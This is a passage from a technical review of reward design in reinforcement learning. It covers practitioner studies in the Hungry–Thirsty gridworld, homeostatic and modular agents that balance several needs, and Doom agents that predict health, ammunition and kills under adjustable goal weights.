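Singh and colleagues define an optimal reward as the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it may face. They use fitness only to compare rewards, and the agent never receives its score. The definition is specific to an agent because a different learner may need a different reward. Q-learning would eventually find the best policy from a reward given only for eating, so the thirst penalty helps because the agent has limited time to learn.

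The idea could also explain exploration, which is a problem for drive reduction. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that hungry rats sometimes explore instead of eating, and that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. If exploration helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, evolution could have made it rewarding in itself.

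The second experiment of 2009 illustrates this with two boxes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before there was anything to eat, so they were ready when food appeared. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone had to start learning then. The experiment shows that a search can produce something like curiosity, although the researchers had already chosen to let the reward depend on the boxes.

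### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

If the best reward depends on the learning algorithm, a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error may fit it to one algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They tested for it in the same domain, with episodes of 200 steps. They excluded reward tables that obviously favor staying at the water, trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196, and ranked those tables by how much the agents ate during training.

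The rankings changed almost completely when the researchers changed the discount factor or the learning rate. The correlation between rankings was 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two learning rates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each table had only 10 runs per setting, and random differences between runs also lower such correlations, so these figures may overstate how much the rankings changed. But clear differences remained when the researchers repeated some comparisons 1,000 times. With a reward of −1 for every condition except 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty, the agent was fed for about 94,000 steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99.

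Booth and colleagues also compared neural-network algorithms on 107 reward tables written by people. Each table lists the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, in that order. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN averaged 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, while A2C averaged 107 fed steps. The best table for both A2C and PPO gave a reward of 1 for every fed step and 0 otherwise, which restates the designer's measure.

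### The rewards that practitioners wrote

The 107 tables came from a study in which Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four US universities. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward table, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. They thought aloud as they worked. Each received $40, and the researchers promised another $10 to those whose agents finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants worked on the 6-by-6 grid. Many struggled, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid.

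To check whether a submitted reward matched the task, the researchers directly computed the best policy for that reward, using the participant's discount factor. They compared how much an agent following that policy would eat with how much it would eat under the best policy for the task itself. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether an agent manages to learn. When food and water were in neighboring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 53% had misstated the task, since participants knew that their reward had to work in every layout. Some failures may come from the participant's choice of discount factor rather than from the table.

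One participant, P23, wrote a table that shows how a reward can pass one layout and fail another:

| Condition | Task reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

In the 4-by-4 grid, food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. Suppose that every move succeeds and that an agent that keeps drinking never becomes thirsty. The alternative to staying at the water is to shuttle between water and food, turning back whenever thirst returns. The average rewards per step are then:

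| Reward | Stay and drink | Shuttle, 3 steps apart | Shuttle, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P23's reward | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Under the task reward, shuttling is best in both layouts. Under P23's reward, it is best only when the food is close. An agent that stays at the water receives 0.5 per step. Relative to that, an agent gains 0.5 for each step it is fed and not thirsty, and loses 0.55 for each step it is hungry and thirsty. An agent that reaches the food eats ten meals on average, but thirst has returned by the last one, so it gains 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 from the visit. It then loses 1.65 if it walks back thirsty over 3 steps, but 4.95 over 9. The long trip therefore yields less reward than staying at the water even when it succeeds, and 61% of long trips fail because thirst returns on the way.

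The mistake is to reward a good condition at every step. If the designer instead adds 0.5 to the task reward when a drink ends thirst and subtracts 0.5 when thirst returns, the agent gains no extra reward by staying at the water. This two-way reward is close to the form in the shaping theorem, and shuttling remains best in both layouts.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on two reward tables that differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. At the end of training, agents were fed for an average of 31.6 out of 200 steps with [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and 1.2 steps with [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5]. The best possible policy averages about 96. The agents' averages cover three algorithms with many settings, and results for the first table varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43.

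Most of Booth and colleagues' participants (83%) designed their tables by ranking how good each condition was. P25 set the best condition to 1 and the worst to −1, judged that having no thirst was better than having no hunger, and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this table is to drink forever. About 30% of participants commented on how rewards add up or how often the agent would be in each condition. One of them, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go".

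Participants also abandoned rewards that worked. They tried 4.1 tables each on average, and 97% added shaping although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone. Booth and colleagues retrained each participant's tables with DDQN, PPO and A2C in standard settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a table the participant had dropped beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several tables and submitted one that passed in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

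P20, for example, got 138,092 fed steps with DDQN using [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which led to 1,031. Under the same assumptions as in P23's example, shuttling even at 9 steps earns an average of about 24 per step with P20's submitted table, against 15 for staying at the water, so the agent failed to learn the behavior that the table rewards most.

The 68% figure for overfitting is less reliable than the 53% figure for misstating the task. A margin of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is only 4 steps per episode, and results vary greatly from run to run. With several tables and three algorithms to compare, some participants probably exceeded the margin by chance. Both figures also come from small groups. If the participants were a random sample of practitioners, the 95% intervals would be roughly 36% to 70% for misstating the task and 47% to 84% for overfitting.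 The participants were mostly students with an hour to work, so professionals with more time might do better.

In a domain this small, researchers can compute the best policy and so distinguish a wrong reward from a failure to learn, which they usually cannot do in a large game. But hunger here is either present or absent and returns after one step, unlike a food supply that runs down slowly. Participants also could reward conditions but not changes in them. The mistake in P23's table could occur in any game that rewards being healthy, but the study cannot show how common it is elsewhere.

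### Later studies of reward design

Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 study used the same domain but gave 11 practitioners the easier task of choosing the better of two ready-made tables. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the tables and a ranked set of 12 example episodes. When they also saw a score for how closely each table's ranking of the episodes matched an expert's, they chose correctly 93% of the time, or 95% with an added chart. The expert's ranking came directly from the designer's measure, so the score nearly gave participants the answer. The 65% result is more useful because it suggests that practitioners find it hard to predict behavior from four numbers even when they don't have to invent them.

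In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had eleven other practitioners adjust the weights of eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the alignment score, and in 20% if not. The group without the score had only five people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Practitioners in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, and their difficulties suggest that reward design is also hard outside the gridworld.

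*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the score predicts which rewards will produce good agents only after researchers have collected enough judgments about which behavior is better.

Having a language model write the reward does not remove the problem either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving. They compared how the model's reward and the true reward ranked the same 500 episodes. Giving the model a very detailed description of the true reward often produced no better match than giving it none. Rewards built from the model's comparisons of pairs of imagined outcomes matched the true reward more closely.

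## Agents that keep several needs in balance

In the Hungry–Thirsty domain, the agent is either hungry or not, and success depends only on hunger. An animal has a harder task because it has to keep several levels near their setpoints, and each level falls while the animal attends to another. To train an agent to do the same, a designer can combine all the needs in one reward or give each need its own reward and learner.

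### Combining needs in one reward

Keramati and Gutkin's drive function is one of many ways to combine needs. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, note that the designer may choose any measure of distance from the setpoints. The choice affects which need the agent attends to first. Suppose food and water both have a setpoint of 10, food is at 2 and water is at 7. Depending on how the designer computes the drive, one more unit of either earns these rewards:

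| Drive | Food from 2 to 3 | Water from 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the deviations | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the squared deviations | 15 | 5 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Square root of the summed fourth powers | 14.8 | 0.5 |
| Largest deviation only | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, water is worth as much as food, although the agent is much closer to starving than to dying of thirst. Squaring favors food because going from 8 units short of food to 7 lowers the drive by 64 − 49 = 15, while going from 3 units short of water to 2 lowers it by only 9 − 4 = 5. If both resources are equally close, the agent eats until it is 3 units short of food, then alternates between the two.

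This preference can reverse when the food is farther away than the water. With squared deviations, the unit of food is worth three times as much as the unit of water. At a discount factor of 0.95, the food is still the better choice if it is up to 21 steps farther away, but at 0.5 it can be only one step farther.

Squaring also makes the units of measurement matter more. Measuring food from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 makes every deviation ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large. One remedy is to give each need a weight. Candia-Rivera (2026), in the review *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes adding up weighted penalties for leaving a preferred range and subtracting the total from the task reward. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task then may not compensate for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone does not guarantee this, because a task reward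 of 60 still exceeds a penalty of 50. The review includes no experiment to show which weights would work.

Other robots act only on the largest deviation. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* describes a design by Cañamero in which the needs compete and the robot picks a behavior that serves the most urgent one. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, a social robot called Mini began with every deficit at 50, for a well-being of 50 out of 100. Its well-being rose to about 90 and mostly stayed there over 300 time steps. It could not reach 100 because Mini can reduce only one deficit at a time while the others grow. If well-being is 100 minus the average deficit, as the starting values suggest, the score can hide a large deficit, since four deficits of 10 give the same score as one of 40 and three of zero. The sum of squared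 deficits distinguishes the two cases, because it is 400 in the first and 1,600 in the second.

### One learner for all needs, or one for each

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent that learns from one combined reward with an agent that has a separate learner for each need. Both were placed in a gridworld with four resources. Each resource is most plentiful at one point and thins out around it, and the four points form a square with sides of 10 steps. When the agent enters a cell, its level for each need rises by the amount of the matching resource there. The resources never run out.

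Each of the agent's four levels starts at 0.5, has a setpoint of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The agent begins in the center and sees 40 numbers, which cover its own levels and the resources on a patch of 3 by 3 squares. It gets a single run of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels fall. Over the run, each level loses a total of 120 units, 24 times its setpoint. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful fills that need while the other three levels fall.

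The agent with one learner uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by a form of Q-learning. The network takes the 40 numbers and estimates the future reward of each of the four moves. The agent makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore. Its reward is the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's drive, which here is the square root of the summed fourth powers.

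The modular agent has four such networks. Each takes the same 40 numbers as input but receives a reward for only one need, equal to the fall in that need's squared deviation. At each step, the program adds up the four estimates for each move and picks the move with the highest total. Every network then learns from the result. The researchers used smaller networks for the modular agent so that each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers in total.

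An invented example with two needs and three moves shows how the vote works:

| Move | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, towards food | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Right, towards water | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Up, towards a little of each | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The agent goes up, although neither learner ranks that move first. A more urgent need has more influence on the total, because a level far from its setpoint offers larger rewards, which make its learner's estimates larger.

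The vote has a theoretical weakness because it adds up estimates of futures that cannot all happen. In Q-learning, the estimate for a move assumes that the learner's own best moves will follow. The food learner's estimate therefore assumes that the agent will always do what is best for food, and the water learner's estimate assumes the same for water. The error is probably small with the discount factor of 0.5 that Dulberg and colleagues used, because a reward five steps away counts for only about 3% of its value.

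### How the two agents compared

Dulberg and colleagues first checked that the single learner could do the task. Averaged over the last 1,000 steps, its levels were close to each setpoint they tried, though slightly below. They then tuned its settings, including the discount factor, and used the same settings for the modular agent, so any advantage from the tuning went to the single learner. To compare the agents, they added up the four deviations at each step and averaged the total over the second half of the run.

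The first comparison varied the amount of random exploration. Both agents started with only random moves and reduced them to 1% over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods. The length of the period made almost no difference to the modular agent, which did as well as or better than the best single learners even with a period of one step.

The researchers suggest that the modular agent explores as a side effect of its conflicting needs. When the food learner wins the vote and the agent walks to the food, the other three learners get experience of squares that their own votes would not have led to. Exploitation by one learner therefore serves as exploration for the others. An agent with a single learner has no such conflict, so it depends on random moves to find the other resources. This was a hypothesis in 2022, because the experiment showed that the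 modular agent needed little random exploration but did not isolate the reason.

The second comparison tested how the agents cope with a sudden change. After 15,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had seen. They ran each type of agent 50 times. Before the change, the modular agent reached stable levels sooner, while the single learner overshot its setpoints at first. After the change, the modular agent kept the other three needs stable, but the single learner's control of them got worse and did not clearly recover.

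The unfamiliar reading may have disrupted the single learner's network, but the reward formula is another possible explanation. The fixed level is 15 units from its setpoint, so it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the root. If another need then improves from 2 units short to 1, the drive falls by only 0.03. Without the fixed level, and with the remaining needs at their setpoints, the same improvement would earn a reward of 3. If the program applied the formula as printed, the fixed level cut this reward about ninetyfold. In the modular agent, the learner for that need would still receive 3.

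The two agents therefore differ in their rewards as well as in their number of learners. The modular agent's four rewards add up to the fall in the sum of squared deviations. Unlike the single learner's drive, this sum gives food a value that doesn't depend on thirst. A single learner rewarded for reducing this sum would show how much of the modular agent's advantage comes from having separate learners. The first comparison is less open to this objection because no need was fixed at an extreme value, but the rewards differed there too.

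The 2022 experiments all used four needs, and the researchers predicted that modular agents' advantage would grow with more. They tested this in simulations across a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents could still keep their needs in balance as the number of needs increased, and also coped with environments that changed over time. The researchers attribute both results to the exploration that comes from conflict and to more efficient representation by the separate networks.

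The second explanation is that each separate learner's network has less to learn. That learner's reward depends on the level of one need, so the network can learn to ignore most of the other levels. The single learner's reward depends on the combination of all the levels. If each level can take ten distinguishable values, there are 10,000 combinations for four needs and 100 million for eight.

That advantage may shrink when needs interact. In the 2022 gridworld, each resource affects only one need. In real bodies, needs affect one another, as Yoshida and colleagues explain in their review of homeostatic reinforcement learning. A fever moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps the body fight an infection, so minimizing total deviation may require making one deviation worse at first. A separate temperature learner would treat the fever as a loss, and the infection learner's values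 would have to outweigh that loss. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the simple sum with another learner that adjusts the weight of each need.

### Simulated bodies that learn to move

An agent with a body has to control its joints to reach anything, whereas a gridworld agent moves one square by choosing a direction. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control such low-level movement through a homeostatic objective. The agents receive information about their surroundings, the state of their moving parts, and internal levels such as energy. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the total reward combines the homeostatic reward with a penalty computed from the body's movement, so it is not purely homeostatic.

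The agents learned to move their whole bodies although they were not rewarded for walking. They have to move to get food, which brings their levels back towards the setpoint. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe this as movement acquired as a side effect of controlling internal states. The movement penalty probably influences how the agents walk, since wasteful motion lowers the total reward, but it gives them no reason to start walking.

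A simpler reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behavior. Such a reward is still positive for food captured after the agent has reached its setpoint, whereas a homeostatic reward becomes negative at that point.

Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues also compared ways of turning the drive into a reward, and found that the change in drive worked best. An alternative is to penalize the agent by its current drive at every step. By the algebra of Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the same behavior is best under both rewards as long as the discount factor is below 1 and no episode ends early. Any advantage of using the change in drive would therefore have to come from easier learning. Suppose the drive is the squared deviation and a meal takes the agent from 8 units short to 7. The change in drive gives +15, while the alternative gives −49, and the agent has to learn that going without food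 would have given −64 before it can recognize that the meal helped.

The two rewards may also favor different behavior if episodes can end early. An agent penalized in proportion to its drive at every step receives no further penalties once it dies, so a quick death can bring a smaller total penalty than a slow return to the setpoint. If the reward is instead the reduction in drive, staying hungry brings no penalty, but the designer still has to make sure that the final step does not reset the drive to zero and reward the agent for dying.

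Earlier studies had stayed with small problems, so Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, applied deep reinforcement learning to agents with many inputs and continuous motor control, where each action is a set of adjustable forces or positions instead of a choice from a short list. The review by Yoshida and colleagues reports that later agents also learned from images, and that in 2024 the same three researchers showed that the approach could work on a real-world system. Yoshida is the review's first author, so its favorable account of these results is not independent.

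Nutrition adds a difficulty because one food can serve several needs and an excess can be as harmful as a shortage. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023) applies homeostatic reward to animals that have to balance their nutrients. Suppose an animal lacks 4 units each of protein and carbohydrate. One food provides 3 units of protein and 1 of carbohydrate, and another provides 1 and 3. Eating one portion of each brings both nutrients to their setpoints. Eating two portions of the first food leaves the animal with 2 units too much protein and 2 too little carbohydrate, a sum of squared deviations of 8. Both meals contain 8 units of nutrients, so an agent that counted only the total could not distinguish them.

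### Experiments since 2025

An agent can also prepare for a shortage before it begins. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents have several internal variables that decay over time, and the resources they need are in different places, so the needs compete. The agents minimize a combination of the variables' deviations from their setpoints and the effort of moving. The researchers calculated the best behavior directly for one-dimensional worlds. For two-dimensional worlds, they used evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best-performing neural networks.

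When resources were sparse, the agents used planning strategies such as stocking up. Penalizing the squared deviation from a setpoint makes stocking up worthwhile for the same reason it makes early shivering worthwhile in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. If a trip uses up 10 units of food, an agent that leaves at its setpoint ends the trip 10 units short, and its squared deviation averages about 33 over the trip. If it first eats 5 extra units, it starts 5 above the setpoint and ends 5 below, and the average falls to about 8. These agents did not have to learn their strategies from reward during their lifetimes, so the result shows what good behavior looks like, but a reinforcement learning agent might still fail to find it.

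Researchers have also studied what an agent can learn from its internal readings alone. Homeostatic reward depends only on the levels, so an agent that remembers its previous reading and sees the current one has enough information to work out the reward it just received. Yoshida (2025) proposes that a network with memory could use this to learn how to adapt when conditions change. The experiments use a bandit task that changes over time, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options to keep its internal state stable.

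Some recent work uses the word "homeostatic" for quite different variables. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) calls its internal variables stress, curiosity and confidence, but they are statistics about the learning process. Stress, for example, is a running average of how much worse outcomes are than the agent predicted. These variables adjust the settings of PPO and do not enter the reward. High stress raises the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

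Tiwari tested this on a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, gravity roughly tripled and the pole's mass doubled. The agent with the internal variables recovered in 45 episodes, while ordinary PPO never did. But PPO's learning rate had by then decayed to 0.00001, while stress raised the other agent's to about 0.0018, 180 times as high. A PPO agent with a constant learning rate might also have recovered. Stress settled at about 4.0, above the 3.5 it had reached during the initial failure, so the experiment gives little evidence that the agent kept stress in balance.

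## Health, ammunition and kills in Doom

A designer who combines several needs in one reward has to weight them before training, and usually has to train a new agent to change the weights. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, avoided this for agents that play Doom, a 1993 first-person shooting game. Their agent learns to predict how each action will change its health, its ammunition and its number of kills. It compares these predictions using the designer's weights, which the designer can change after training.

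### From predictions to an action

At each step, a neural network receives the screen as a grayscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, along with the current measurements of health, ammunition and kills. It also receives a goal vector, a list of weights for how much each measurement matters. If a weight is negative, the agent acts to lower that measurement.

The agent can press eight buttons in any combination, which gives it 256 actions. For each action, the network predicts how much each of the three measurements will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, for a total of 18 predictions. A step lasts 114 milliseconds, so the longest prediction reaches 3.66 seconds ahead.

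The correct answers come from the game. If the character has 80 health when it acts and 65 health 16 steps later, the correct answer for that action and delay is −15. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the squared difference between predicted and actual changes, added up over all measurements and delays. A prediction of −10 here would add 25 to the loss, before any scaling. The agent collects examples by playing. It starts with random actions and increasingly takes the action that scores best under its current goal.

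To score an action, the program divides the predicted changes in ammunition by 7.5 and those in health by 30, which is how much they typically vary during random play. It leaves kills as they are. For each measurement it then adds up the changes after 8, 16 and 32 steps, counting the first two at half weight, and multiplies the total by the measurement's weight in the goal vector. The sum over the measurements is the action's score. Suppose the network makes these predictions:

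| Action | Measurement | After 8 steps | After 16 steps | After 32 steps | Scaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Ammunition | −3 | −6 | −9 | −1.8 |
| Shoot | Health | −3 | −9 | −15 | −0.7 |
| Shoot | Kills | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Run to a health kit | Ammunition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run to a health kit | Health | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Run to a health kit | Kills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dosovitskiy and Koltun's usual goal gives ammunition and health a weight of 0.5 each and kills a weight of 1. Under this goal, shooting scores −0.9 for ammunition, −0.35 for health and 2.5 for kills, a total of 1.25. Running scores 0.5, so the agent shoots. If only health counts, with a weight of 1, shooting scores −0.7 and running scores 1, so the agent runs.

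Unlike in the example, the real network's predictions also depend on the goal, because what happens in the next 3.66 seconds depends partly on what the agent goes on to do. As with a two-way reward, a loss of health and an equal gain within the same period cancel out.

### Comparison with reward-trained agents

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested the method in four scenarios. In the first, the character's health falls steadily while it collects health kits in a square room. The second moves this task to a maze and adds poison vials that the character must avoid. In the third and fourth, the battle scenarios, monsters attack the character in a maze containing health kits and ammunition. The fourth has a more complicated maze than the third. An episode lasts one minute unless the character dies.

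They compared their agent with a DQN and with A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic on many copies of the game at once. In the battle scenarios, both learned from a reward based on the same three measurements, with the same weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The table gives averages over three training runs of 50 million steps each:

| Scenario | Result | DQN | A3C | Future prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
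| Room | Final health | 89.1 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Maze with poison | Final health | 25.4 | 59.3 | 84.1 |
| Battle | Kills | 1.2 | 5.6 | 33.5 |
| Harder battle | Kills | 0.4 | 6.7 | 16.5 |

They also entered a version of the agent in a 2016 tournament, where the agents fought one another on maps they had not seen. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) reports that it won with a score of 256, counted as kills minus suicides, while the runner-up scored 164. Lample and Chaplot trained the runner-up on a fixed reward, as they describe in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

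The tournament results depended on more than the training methods. Dosovitskiy and Koltun had programmed their agent's choice of weapon by hand, and Lample and Chaplot's agent crouched all the time, which made it hard to hit. In 2017 the organizers banned crouching and entered the previous winner again as a baseline. It came third with 221, while an updated version of Lample and Chaplot's agent won with 275.

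A3C can do better in Doom than its low scores in the battle scenarios suggest. Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, used it to win the tournament's other 2016 track, which was played on a known map and which Dosovitskiy and Koltun did not enter. They started training against weak opponents on a small map and made the task harder in stages. *Sample Factory* (2020) reports that reward-trained agents scored well above Dosovitskiy and Koltun's future-prediction agents in both battle scenarios. It trained them on a system that can collect billions of steps of play within hours.

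### What the extra predictions contribute

Dosovitskiy and Koltun also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They used the first battle maze with wall textures that the agent had not seen in training, and counted kills:

| Measurements predicted | Six delays | Longest delay only |
|---|---|---|
| Health, ammunition and kills | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Kills only | 10.3 | 5.0 |

"Learning to Act by Predicting the Future" concluded that several measurements give a better training signal than a single number. Kills are rare, but health and ammunition change often, so the network has more to learn from.

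However, an agent that predicts only kills must also choose its actions by kills alone. The experiment therefore changes the agent's goal as well as its training signal, and the tests with new goals suggest that the goal matters a lot.

In another version, the network made all the predictions but did not receive the current measurements as input, and kills fell from 22.6 to 19.4. Giving the agent these measurements helped, but much less than having it predict how they would change.

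### Changing the goal after training

For the tests with new goals, Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with the usual weights throughout. Two others got new random weights in each episode, either between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. After training, they gave all three agents the same goals in the first battle scenario:

| Goal after training | Result | Usual weights | Random, 0 to 1 | Random, −1 to 1 |
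|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mixture | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| Kills only | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Usual mixture | Final health | 97.0 | 96.9 | 94.3 |
| Health only | Final health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| More health and ammunition, fewer kills | Final health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

Agents trained with random weights made slightly fewer kills on the usual goal than the agent trained with one set of weights, but did much better on the other goals. The agent trained with one set had never seen its goal input change, so it could not learn what a different goal meant. The goal in the last row describes a pacifist, and only the agent trained with negative weights did well on it, ending with 83.6 health, 89.4 ammunition and no kills. The range of weights used in training therefore limits which goals an agent can follow later.

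All three agents got fewer kills when the goal was kills alone than when it was the usual mixture, and they ended with less health when the goal was health alone. The likely reason is that the agents predict only 3.66 seconds ahead. Running out of ammunition prevents kills later than that, so an agent that counts only kills has little reason to collect ammunition. The agent trained with the usual weights ended the kills-only test with an average of 0.3 ammunition and −3.7 health. Similarly, shooting a monster may reduce health now but prevent larger losses later than the agent can predict.

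The weights on health and ammunition thus shape the reward, because they represent kills that lie too far ahead for the agent to predict. A designer who wants kills should therefore give weight to health and ammunition too. In the earlier experiment, predicting kills alone cut kills by more than half, and the change of goal may account for much of that drop. Switching the goal to kills alone cut kills by about a third for the agent trained on weights between 0 and 1, even though its training signal had included all three measurements. The goal's exact share of the larger drop is uncertain, because the earlier experiment varied the maze's wall textures and the tests with new goals did not. Training an agent to predict all three measurements while always choosing actions by kills alone would separate the effect of the goal from that of the training signal.

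### Fixed rewards for health and ammunition

Lample and Chaplot rewarded their agent for kills and penalized suicides. As shaping, they added a reward for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and penalties for losing health and for shooting or losing ammunition. Changing any of these rewards or penalties would have required more training.

Lample and Chaplot's first agents fired constantly, so that they would hit any enemy that walked into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition did not stop this, and with a large one the agents never fired. Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agents could not tell whether an enemy was in view, so they used information from the game engine to train the network to detect enemies as well. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4 with this extra task and below 2 without it. Adjustable weights would probably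 not have solved the problem, because an agent that cannot recognize an enemy also cannot predict which shots will hit.

The agents also tended to stay in one place and wait for enemies, so Lample and Chaplot trained a second network to explore whenever no enemy was visible. They rewarded it for picking up items and, in small amounts, for the distance it covered. On unfamiliar maps, the ratio of kills to deaths rose from 3.12 to 6.94.

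*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) gives the full list of amounts for a more recent Doom agent, whose recorded play served to train a neural network that simulates the game:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | 1,000 |
| Hitting an enemy | 300 |
| Getting hit | −100 |
| Dying | −5,000 |
| Picking up an item or weapon | 100 |
| Finding a secret | 500 |
| Change in health or armor | 10 per point, up or down |
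| Gaining ammunition | 10 per unit |
| Using ammunition | −1 per unit |

The agent also earned at least 20 points for each new area, and more for distant ones, but it had still not explored all of the game's locations by the end of training. It gains points when its health rises and loses them when its health falls. A hit that takes 20 health loses it 200 points plus the fixed 100, as much as it earns for hitting an enemy once. The reward for ammunition mostly counts gains. Collecting ten units and firing them all earns a net 90 points before any hits. Each unit fired loses 1 point, so firing earns points overall if more than one shot in 300 hits an enemy, and the agent is unlikely to stop shooting to save ammunition. The researchers say the reward function is the only part of their method that is specific to Doom.

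### Choosing the weights

With Dosovitskiy and Koltun's goal vectors, practitioners can train one agent and watch it play under many different weights, though they still have to decide which behavior they want. In the Hungry–Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues, practitioners had to train a new agent for each reward they wanted to test.

A fixed goal vector also values a point of health the same at 10 health as at 90, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's theory a need becomes more important as it grows. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) addressed this by adding a small network that reads the current measurements and sets the weights. They kept Dosovitskiy and Koltun's trained predictor unchanged and evolved the small network over 5,000 one-minute games, compared with about 95,000 for the original training.

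In the original battle scenario, the evolved weights brought no significant improvement. Ellefsen and Torresen then doubled the monsters' health, started the character with 10% health and no ammunition, and subtracted 100 from the score for dying. The original weights now made the agent too aggressive, and it often died. A handwritten rule that made the agent avoid fights and gather health when its health fell below 50% did better, and the evolved network did better still. But the best evolved network did not respond to health. It put more weight on collecting ammunition when ammunition was low, and more on attacking otherwise. Since evolution had selected this network for its score in the harder game, some of its advantage over the original weights may come from better average weights rather than from changing them during play.

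Designers can also automate the choice of weights when they are part of the reward. For one-on-one matches, *Sample Factory* describes a population of eight agents, each with its own reward weights for events such as kills, new weapons and lost armor. At regular intervals, the program randomly changed the weights of the less successful agents, or replaced an agent with a copy of the best one if that agent won less than half as often. Winning was the only measure of success. Singh and colleagues had used fitness in the same way to choose rewards for their gridworld agents. The program also varied other settings, including the learning rate, so the results do not show how much the reward weights contributed. Designers of much larger systems, including the one for Dota 2, have used fixed weights.

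Adjusting the weights does not help if the measurements leave out something that matters. The tournament subtracted a point for each suicide. Wydmuch and colleagues counted 41 suicides by Dosovitskiy and Koltun's agent and 3 by Lample and Chaplot's, which had trained with a penalty for suicide. Other differences, such as the choice of weapons, may also have contributed. But if the only measurements are health, ammunition and kills, a designer can discourage suicide only by giving more weight to health, which also makes the agent more cautious towards enemies.

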